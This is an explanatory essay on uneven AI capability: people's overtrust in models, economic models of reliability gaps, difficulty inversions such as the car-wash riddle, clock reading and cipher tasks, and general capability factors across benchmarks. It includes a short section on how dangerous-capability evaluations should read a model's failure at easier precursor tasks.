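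The researchers showed each participant a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then showed how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The difference between the two estimates measures how far the person generalised. The survey produced 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks that cover subjects from law to logical reasoning.

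For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's estimates didn't change. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were likely to change someone's mind, and asked about those more often. BERT's predictions also suggest that mistakes affect people's estimates more than successes do, since the average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour is unlikely to change people's beliefs about whether a model can answer a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer is more likely to. This is a sensible way to judge a person, but it misleads people about a system that can fail easy questions and still answer hard ones.

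A model can answer more questions correctly than another and still be less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who sees the more capable model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics. If the user then asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets two-thirds right. The arithmetic model gets every question right, because the user gives it only the arithmetic ones. The more capable model still produces twice as many right answers, so it is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

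To study this with real models, the researchers let a wrong answer cost α times as much as a right answer is worth. Someone who thinks a model has a probability b of being right should use it when b is at least α(1 − b), which means when

b ≥ α ÷ (1 + α).

The threshold is 50% if α is 1 and 99% if α is 99. The researchers then scored how well people's beliefs matched the answers of eight models. Each question scores b if the model gets it right and α(1 − b) if it gets it wrong, and the researchers rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1.

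| Confidence needed to use the model | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes have serious consequences, because people become overconfident in them.

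The evidence for that reversal is weak. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392, and they come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs are also BERT's predictions of what people would think after seeing one answer, but real users see many.

The scoring also leaves out how often each model is wrong. At the 99% threshold, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, however many there are. Suppose a strong model gets 100 of 500 questions wrong and people accept 63% of its wrong answers, while a weak model gets 300 wrong and people accept 61%. The strong model would score worse, even though people would accept only 63 wrong answers from it and 183 from the weak model.

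Someone who answered "50%" to every question would score 0.5 at every threshold. In the same data, people's estimated beliefs scored well below that for all eight models at thresholds of 90% and above. So people seem to have been overconfident about the weak models as well as the strong ones.

### A user who sees only the average

Gans treats this ignorance as an economic problem. In the model behind his bridge, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer to each task is a number that drifts at random as one moves along the line (a process called Brownian motion), so the answers to distant tasks tend to differ more. The AI knows the exact answers at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length. Between two known points, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line from one to the other. At a distance s from one end of a gap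 of length X, its expected squared error is

s(X − s) ÷ X.

The error is zero at the known points, X/4 in the middle of the gap, and X/6 on average. The AI is competent near the known points.

Using the AI on a task is worth 1 − error/q to the user, and doing without it is worth 0. Here q is the largest error at which the AI is still worth using, so it is low when mistakes do serious harm.

A user who knows only the AI's average quality has to use it for everything or nothing. Her tasks are more likely to fall in long gaps than in short ones, so although the average gap has length 1/λ, the gap around a randomly chosen task has an average length of 2/λ. Her average error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) for a gap of average length, and she should use the AI only if q is at least 1/(3λ).

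This can make managers and staff disagree about the same tool. Suppose q is 1/(4λ), and a manager tests the AI with a benchmark that gives every gap equal weight. The manager measures an error of 1/(6λ) and expects a gain of one-third per task, but the staff encounter an error of 1/(3λ) and lose one-third per task.

Uneven spacing accounts for half of the user's average error, which would fall to 1/(6λ) if the same number of known points were evenly spaced. Gans therefore finds that a developer who can add only one known point should put it in the middle of the longest gap.

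Gans's argument assumes that tasks arrive evenly along the line, and this assumption affects how strongly errors cluster where users meet them. In practice, people probably write most about the things they do most, so training text may be densest where users need it. A benchmark of unusual, difficult questions would then make a model look less reliable than it is in ordinary use. Gans's argument shows that an average can mislead, but we need data to tell whether it overstates or understates a real system's reliability.

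### What it is worth to know the map

If the user could see the AI's expected error on each task, she would use it only where that error was below q. The value of this knowledge is the loss she avoids, which Gans writes as the average of (error/q − 1) over all tasks, counting tasks where the error is below q as zero. When q is 1/(3λ), using the AI for every task has no net value. Knowing where it is reliable would then be worth about 0.34 per task, where a perfect answer is worth 1, and she would use it for roughly 60% of tasks.

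Users may not be able to tell when AI has failed. A working paper by Catalini, Hui and Wu, described in The Straits Times, uses the term "runaway risk zone" for work that is easy to automate but hard to check, such as engineering calculations that look fine until a storm exposes an error.

A made-up case shows how two models with the same average accuracy can differ in value. A travel agent gets 100 questions a week, 20 each about visas, luggage, refunds, timetables and hotels. A right AI answer saves her $1 of time, and a wrong one costs her $4. Two models each answer 80 questions correctly. The even model gets 16 right on every topic, and she can't tell which four are wrong. The uneven model gets every luggage question wrong and everything else right.

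| What she does | Weekly value of the even model | Weekly value of the uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it for everything | $0 | $0 |
| Answers luggage questions herself | $0 | $80 |
| Answers visa questions herself | $0 | −$20 |

The even model is worth nothing whatever she does, because 80% accuracy only breaks even when a mistake costs four times what a right answer is worth. The uneven model is worth $80 if she knows its weak topic. But visa rules seem harder than luggage allowances, so if she judges by difficulty, she will keep the visa questions for herself and lose $20 a week.

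The travel agent could find the weak topic by checking one answer on each of the five, but real work rarely divides into clear categories, so Gans expects users to learn slowly when their tasks are varied. Still, some users do seem to learn. Some programmers in METR's second experiment said they now attempted different kinds of tasks, which were better suited to AI agents.

What a user has learned can also go out of date. If an update fixes the luggage answers, a travel agent who has stopped asking about luggage won't notice or benefit from the improvement. Gans calls this the abstention trap. In its strict form, she can learn nothing about luggage from answers on the topics she still uses, and she never experiments. She could often escape it by asking one luggage question after each update and checking the answer by hand.

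## Hard tasks passed and easier tasks failed

Testing a model without a user rules out user mistakes as the cause of a failure. Many of these tests look for difficulty inversions, where a model passes a harder task and fails an easier one.

### The car wash

In February 2026 a riddle spread on social media. Someone who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through one service, put the question to 53 of them. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 recommended walking, mostly on the grounds that the distance is short and walking saves fuel.

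Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five models were right every time, 33 were wrong every time and 15 varied. The overall success rate hardly changed, from 21% (11 of 53) in the single run to 20% (106 of 530) in the repeats, although Wunderlich treats this as a worse result. The repeats do show that most of the failures were consistent rather than bad luck.

Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. That is low for a question with such an obvious answer. Some participants probably answered without reading the question, but random guessing could explain all the wrong answers only if 57% of participants had guessed, which seems too many. So some people who read the question probably got it wrong too. The question is still much easier for people than it was for most of these models.

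A right answer to one such question isn't strong evidence either. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old Google model, was right in all ten runs, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in four. Perplexity's Sonar got the single run right by arguing that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It made the same argument in all ten repeats but recommended walking.

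Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tried to separate models that take account of the car from models that merely lean towards driving. They began with seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because this let them calculate the exact probability of each answer. They scored a model's preference as

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

so a score above zero means that walking is the likelier answer. They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

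The researchers found that each model's preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for the car wash as for the coffee shop, but started lower for the car wash. Needing the car made driving more likely, but it did not make most models prefer driving at every distance. Six of the seven still preferred walking to the car wash at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

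The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance when the task required the car, but its scores also fell with distance. For coffee 10 metres away, its score was only 0.9, which makes walking about two and a half times as likely as driving. Its scores were about 2.5 lower on average when it needed the car, which was enough to take them below zero. If it had started with a stronger preference for walking, the same shift would have left it with the wrong answer. In Opper's test this model was right only once in ten runs, so its success also depended on how the researchers asked.

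Li and colleagues also replaced the words that gave the distance or the goal, to see which mattered more. The distance mattered from 1.2 to 38 times as much as the goal, depending on the replacement. Because this ratio varied so much, they base their conclusion on the distance curves.

Their third test, CORE-100, consists of 100 everyday choices, each in two versions. In one version, an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option. In the other, a small edit removes the requirement, so the tempting option is right, as it would be for someone going to the car wash only to buy a gift card. The table gives the share of answers that followed the requirement in each version, for four of the ten models and for the people who checked the questions.

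| | Requirement applies (higher is better) | Requirement removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

A model that always chose the cautious option would score 100% in the first column, even if it ignored the details of the situation. Subtracting the second column from the first penalises this. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first to fourth among the ten models, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro does better than people. The human scores overstate how well people do, because the researchers kept only questions on which most raters agreed.

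Models did worst on questions like the car wash, where some object has to be at the destination. They followed the requirement in 73% of those cases, compared with 92% or more for every other kind. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models haven't solved the car-wash problem. Their conclusion is fair for GPT-5.4, which got about half of these questions right, but not for Claude Opus 4.6, which got almost every question right when a requirement applied. The researchers queried the commercial models in July 2026, when OpenAI already had newer models than GPT-5.4.

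The prompt can greatly change how often a model is right. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) had a model write down the situation and then the task before answering, and it was right in 17 of 20 trials. In all 17 it wrote that the task was to get the car to the car wash, and in the three failures it described getting the person there. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with this short prompt alone. When the same text was inside a longer prompt from a commercial product, the model was right in zero to six of 20 trials.

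So Claude Sonnet 4.6 could get this question right but often didn't. It is less certain that the short prompt made it reason better, because these two prompt studies asked only the version in which driving is correct. If every question calls for caution, a prompt that makes a model more cautious about everything will raise its score even if its reasoning hasn't improved. Li and colleagues used both versions of each question to test three broadly similar prompts on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model clearly helped, by four percentage points.

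### Clocks and olympiad problems

According to Stanford's AI Index 2026, the best model reads analog clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Yet AI has succeeded at the International Math Olympiad, which people find far harder than reading a clock. Poor image processing alone could explain the low clock score, since the model has to read the clock from a picture, while olympiad problems are text.

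Some AI models seem to fall back on a common answer when they can't read a clock. *Lost in Time* (2025) tested seven models on simple clocks that showed whole hours. All seven misread 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00, but only one misread 12:00. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), GPT-5 answered "10:10" for more than 20% of real-world clock images, and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so for 73%, although few of the clocks showed that time. Watch advertisements traditionally show ten past ten, so training data probably contain many pictures of it.

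### The same procedure in common and rare versions

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, looked for this kind of fallback in text. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it. The researchers chose tasks with one correct answer that anyone can work out by a fixed procedure, so it shouldn't matter how common the answer is.

One of these tasks is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". A text-prediction model in effect looks for the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule, that is the output for which

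P(input | output) × P(output)

is largest. The first factor measures how well a decoded message fits the code. The second measures how common the message is as a piece of text.

Only one message fits a given code, so the first factor, fit, should be zero for every other message, and the second, how common the message is, should make no difference. But a model's estimates of fit are never exact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the right message a fit of 0.9 and a similar but wrong one 0.05, and that the wrong message is 100 times as common. The products are in the ratio 0.9 to 5, so the model picks the wrong message. GPT-4 made errors of this type. In one coded sentence, people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed".

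The researchers drew two main predictions from this argument. Models should do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. They should also do worse when the task is rare in the training data, because having fewer examples makes their estimates of fit noisier.

To test the second prediction, the researchers paired common tasks with rare ones that need the same procedure.

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
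|---|---|---|
| Decode or encode a shift cipher | Shift of 13 | Shift of 12 |
| Disguise English words | Pig Latin, which adds "-ay" | An invented variant, which adds "-uv" |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | From second letters |
| Calculate a linear function | (9/5)x + 32 | (7/5)x + 31 |
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order | Reverse alphabetical order |

Internet forums use the shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it is over 100 times as common online as the shift of 12. The common linear function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the rare one has no particular use. The researchers explained each task in the prompt and included an example when the instructions might be ambiguous. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on 1,000 examples of each kind of acronym and 100 of each version of the other paired tasks.

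GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and fewer than 3% with any other shift. A person who can decode a shift of 13 by counting back along the alphabet can decode a shift of 12 the same way. All five models also did better at first-letter acronyms than second-letter ones, and better at alphabetical order than its reverse. Some of the other comparisons are uninformative, because the weaker models scored close to zero on both versions.

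The first prediction also held. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely one. On a task that involved swapping "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, accuracy fell from 83% for likely results to 2% for unlikely ones. The models were also often better at counting to round numbers. GPT-4 counted lists of 30 words more accurately than lists of 29.

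The strength of this design is that it fixes the procedure and varies only how common the task or the answer is. Its main weakness is that the researchers didn't test people on the same examples. People probably also find sorting backwards or picking out second letters a little harder than the common versions. The shift ciphers are the cleanest comparison, since counting back 12 letters is no harder than counting back 13. But Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so training on text doesn't always produce GPT-4's pattern.

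GPT-4 and the others answered without working through intermediate steps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Much of the difference between common and rare versions of a task disappeared. For example, o1-preview scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words, the common version, and 99.9% when using the second letters.

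But a difference is hard to see when both scores are nearly perfect, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted alphabetically much better than in reverse. Its accuracy also still depended on how likely the answer was. It decoded 92% of ciphers when the message was likely text and 47% when the message was very unlikely. On acronyms, where accuracy was almost equal, o1 used far more intermediate text for the rare version, which uses second letters. This suggests that second letters were harder for it, but that the extra text was enough to get them right.

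These scores come from models from 2023 and 2024. The method will stay useful for longer, because McCoy and colleagues predicted where models would fail and then tested those predictions, instead of collecting failures and explaining them afterwards.

### Failures that people went looking for

One objection to much of this evidence is that people hunt for failures, share the funniest and ignore ordinary successes, and that developers soon fix the failures that become famous. The car-wash riddle has become famous. In a later poll by Opper, Perplexity's Sonar Pro answered it correctly but cited the car-wash test itself, including an explanation of why models fail it, so it had probably found the answer on the web.

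ARC-AGI-3 supports the objection on a much larger scale, because a failure that looked fundamental had largely disappeared within six months. The ARC Prize Foundation released this benchmark of simple turn-based games in March 2026. The games come with no instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. People can solve all the games, and ARC Prize didn't select its roughly 500 test players for skill at puzzles. The best AI model scored 0.50%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions.

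Some of the failure on ARC-AGI-3 came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes the model writes down. It also drops the oldest moves once the record gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the model's reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them.

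OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. This is consistent with the claim that people can solve them all, because the score also depends on how few moves a player needs. OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, but ARC Prize found a similar effect with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% when the harness preserved its reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still reached 96.7% in that harness with its reasoning effort set to "none".

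The headline comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore misleading, and TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake. Under the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large gain for a few months. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it wants to test every company's model in the same way, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

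A good reply to the objection, though it doesn't cover every case, is that developers can fix a famous question without fixing the weakness behind it. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 still recommended walking and 12 recommended driving. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026) reproduces wrong answers from Gemini and DeepSeek. The question about new tyres had not become famous, and the average model got it wrong more than half the time.

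Hunting for failures also can't explain the CORE-100 results, because Li and colleagues chose the questions by whether people agreed on the answers and fixed each batch before any model saw it. But they chose the type of question because of the car-wash riddle, so their results don't show how often models fail at everyday advice in general. A memorable failure proves that a model has some weakness of that kind, but not how common the weakness is, and ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the example may be out of date within months.

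### How often chance reverses the order

A difficulty inversion occurs when a system passes one task but fails another that people fail less often. To count inversions, a tester compares pairs of tasks that people fail at different rates. Even a system that is consistently better at easier tasks will produce some inversions by chance.

Suppose a model passes an easier task 90% of the time and a harder one 60% of the time, and that the two results are independent. It then passes the harder task and fails the easier one with probability 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. On average, a hundred such pairs would turn out as follows.

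| | Passes harder task | Fails harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Passes easier task | 54 | 36 |
| Fails easier task | 6 | 4 |

The model does better on the task that people also find easier, so the six inversions are not evidence of anything strange about it. There would be no inversions if passing the harder task guaranteed passing the easier one, and there can be at most ten, because the model fails the easier task only ten times. A count of inversions therefore means little until we compare it with the number expected by chance.

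Someone who tries many easy questions is even more likely to find a failure. With a 90% success rate on each, the chance of at least one failure in 20 independent questions is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Repeating the same question is a better test. A model with a 90% success rate on the car-wash question would get it wrong all ten times in about one of every ten billion runs of ten, but 33 of Opper's models got it wrong all ten times. Those failures were real, even though Opper chose the question because it was known to cause trouble.

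### How well human difficulty predicts errors

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), a bigger study, tested whether models and people generally find the same questions hard. It gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. It rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, an estimate of the percentage of people who would fail it, based on human judgments. The estimate depends on the number of carried digits for additions and the number of letters for anagrams.

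Within one kind of task, models got fewer of the questions that people considered harder right, and the correlation was high for almost every combination of model and task. This is important evidence against the strongest version of jaggedness, in which human difficulty does not predict where a model will fail.

The models made mistakes even on the easiest questions, where no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy. GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier science questions, but it improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones overall. Models trained further to follow instructions gave more right answers than the raw models, but also more wrong ones, because they failed to answer less often. In a separate test, people checking the answers often accepted wrong ones, and only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were reasonably safe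 from this error.

Zhou and colleagues call the mismatch "difficulty discordance", but most of it seems to come from models missing some easy questions, rather than doing better on hard questions than on easy ones. If a model passes 80% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, it will fail the easy question and pass the hard one in 8% of random pairs by chance. Some of the easy questions weren't trivial for people either. The example of an easy anagram, "efe" for "fee", has a human failure rate of about 18% on the difficulty scale. Comparing models with people's actual scores on the same questions would be more informative than comparing them with a perfect score.

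The study left out models that use tools or more sophisticated reasoning techniques. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later published dozens of examples of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They describe these examples as anecdotal, and the collection is open to the objection that people went looking for the failures.

More recent evidence shows that a question can become harder for a model even when the reasoning it requires stays the same. Li and colleagues' earlier, broader set of questions than CORE-100 included 19 situations, each in three versions with a strong, medium or weak misleading cue. The unstated requirement applied in all three. Fourteen models averaged 70% accuracy with the strong cue, 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one. People may show the same effect, since 28.5% chose to walk to the car wash, but the researchers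 didn't measure it in people.

### When failing a precursor is evidence of safety

Difficulty inversions matter for safety testing because testers sometimes use an easier task to judge whether a model has a dangerous skill. They may do this when testing the skill directly would take weeks or be hazardous. If a model can't find a simple flaw in a short program, for example, testers might conclude that it can't break into a well-defended network. This inference is sensible for a person, who would normally learn the easier skill first, but a model may fail the easier task and still be capable of the harder one.

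When a model fails a precursor task, how strongly this suggests that it lacks the dangerous skill depends on how often a model with that skill would fail the precursor anyway. In the example with success rates of 90% and 60%, the two results are independent, so failing the easier task is no evidence about the harder one, and the model's chance of passing it is still 60%.

In a more realistic case, again with invented numbers, testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous skill. They know that models without the skill fail the precursor 60% of the time.

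| Share of models with the dangerous skill that fail the precursor | Chance that a model has the skill after it fails |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 40% | 22% |

The failure is very reassuring in the first row but barely changes the estimate in the second. The more often capable models fail at easy tasks, the closer testers' situation is to the second row.

Testers can be fairly confident that they are in the first row if the dangerous task can't be done without the precursor. For example, a model that can't produce any working code, by any means, can't write a working attack program. Testers should be much less confident if the only link is that people usually learn the precursor first. Failing the car-wash riddle would be very poor evidence that a model can't do advanced mathematics. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol solved longstanding open problems in mathematics while scoring 7.8% on simple puzzle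 games.

A model may also be able to use tools for an essential step that it can't perform reliably by itself. McCoy and colleagues found informally that a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code did much better on their tasks. For example, a model that can't reliably count letters can write a program to count them. If a real attacker's model would have tools, a precursor test without tools may rule out a skill that the attacker would have.

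The conditions of the test matter just as much. As McCoy and colleagues observe, a claim that a model can't do something is true only if the model fails with every kind of prompt, so testers need to use the strongest prompts they can find. A tester who tried the car-wash riddle on Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have recorded a success rate of 0% with one long prompt and 100% with the short prompt. The two memory settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games would have had a similar effect on a safety test that used long games. Failure is good evidence that a model can't do a task only after testers have tried hard to get it to succeed, and only for that model, since the next one may pass.

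Testers also need far more attempts than they might expect. A model that succeeds at a precursor task 6% of the time has a 54% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. Someone who can make 50 attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has a 95% chance of getting at least one success from the same model. To rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, testers would have to see about 300 independent attempts all fail.

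## Why scores rise together across models that are each uneven

A language model that beats its rivals at mathematics will probably beat them at programming and science questions too. This seems to conflict with the failures on clocks and car washes, because it suggests that a model that is good at one task will also be good at others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a single general factor of capability across ten benchmarks in an analysis of 156 models, but also notes that models "still struggle with simple, trivial tasks for humans".

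Both findings can be true because the general factor describes differences among models, while jagged intelligence describes how a model differs from people.

### Correlation matrices and principal components

If researchers give many models several tests, they can calculate a correlation for each pair of tests. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one set falls in a straight line as the other rises. A correlation matrix is a table of these numbers with a row and a column for each test. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain this.

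Principal component analysis summarises a matrix of models' test scores. It first puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. The first principal component is the weighted sum of these scaled scores that captures the most variation between models. The second component captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. If the first component's weights are all positive and roughly equal, the component is close to a plain average, and researchers usually call it a general factor.

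In the simple case where every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

r + (1 − r) ÷ K.

Twelve tests that all correlate at 0.73 would give a share of 75%. Five unrelated tests would still give 20%, and chance correlations in a small sample would raise that figure, so a large share is less impressive when there are few tests and few models.

### One large factor and some small ones

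*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. In people, mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation.

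So skills correlate more strongly across models than across people. This is partly because models don't get tired, so researchers can give them very long tests, which are less noisy. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still above the human figure. The tests were also rather alike, since nine of the 12 came from one large exam, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Oddly, the lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test. Models averaged only 31% and 33% on these short sets, not far above guessing, so noise probably explains the low correlation.

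*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 pre-trained models on eight benchmarks. The first principal component of the scores captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. The first was close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

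The 77 models came from 21 families, each a set of models that a developer built with the same recipe at different sizes. Within a family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount. This suggests that, at least for these models, the general factor mostly measures how much computing power went into a model and how efficiently the recipe turned it into ability.

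Those models are now obsolete, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, covers newer ones, up to about GPT-5, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. It used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variation. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models from Anthropic and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

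*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models released up to December 2025. Only 19 of them had scores on all five of its core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among those 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation.

| | Models | Tests | Share of the first factor |
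|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These shares are not directly comparable. Krakauer's is the highest partly because he had the fewest tests. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have raised or lowered its share.

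Other researchers have found several factors instead of one. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Burnell and colleagues found three, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. But comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, so a general factor could still underlie all three. The *ADELE technical blog* treats such conflicts as a sign that existing tests don't cover enough of the relevant abilities. That seems right, because a method that summarises tests can only find abilities that the tests measure.

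### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the general factor in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. Many scores are missing, because developers rarely run old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

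Their solution is to place models and benchmarks on the same scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above it scores 73% and a model two units above it scores 88%.

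A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that predict scores closest to all the known ones at once. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two, so even models that share no benchmark can be compared. The public index now uses 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI requires at least four scores per model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

The index, a single number for each model, explains on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Some of the remaining variation reflects differences between developers. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Two models with the same index can therefore suit different jobs,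 and a model that excels in one narrow area can have a low index.

The index also leaves out human performance, because Ho and colleagues estimate each benchmark's difficulty only from models' scores. If every model struggles to read clocks, the index rates clock reading as difficult, and no model's score suffers for it. A clock test that children pass and a physics exam that most adults fail would get the same difficulty if the same models got the same scores on both. The index therefore cannot show a weakness that all models share, even if it is obvious to a person.

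### Perfectly correlated and increasingly uneven

Scores can rise together while models become more uneven. Suppose three models and some people take a mathematics test and a clock-reading test. A model's human-relative score on each test is here its score minus the people's.

| | Mathematics | Clocks | Human-relative score, mathematics | Human-relative score, clocks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
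| Weak model | 50 | 30 | −10 | −60 | 50 |
| Middle model | 70 | 40 | +10 | −50 | 60 |
| Strong model | 90 | 50 | +30 | −40 | 70 |
| People | 60 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the three models, each gain of 20 points in mathematics comes with a gain of 10 points in clock reading, so the two tests correlate perfectly and the first component accounts for all of the variation. The strongest model is better at both tests than the weakest, but it is also more uneven by human standards, because the gap between its two human-relative scores is 70 points, compared with 50 for the weakest.

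Principal component analysis does not show this because it first subtracts the models' average from each column and divides by their standard deviation. Both columns become −1, 0 and 1, so every model appears exactly as good at clocks as at mathematics. The step removes the information that people find clocks easy.

The gap can shrink even when the correlation is perfect. If the models had scored 30, 60 and 90 on clocks, the correlation would still be 1, but the gap would shrink from 50 points to 30. A correlation can't show whether unevenness is increasing, because that depends on how fast each score rises and how well people do on the same tasks.

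If a researcher adds the people to the analysis as a fourth test-taker, the correlation between the two tests falls from 1 to 0.02, and the general factor almost disappears.

Something similar happens with real data. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, to a table of models, some from 2026. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single index can rank the test-takers correctly on both, so to fit one, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. Those are exactly the benchmarks where models look jagged.

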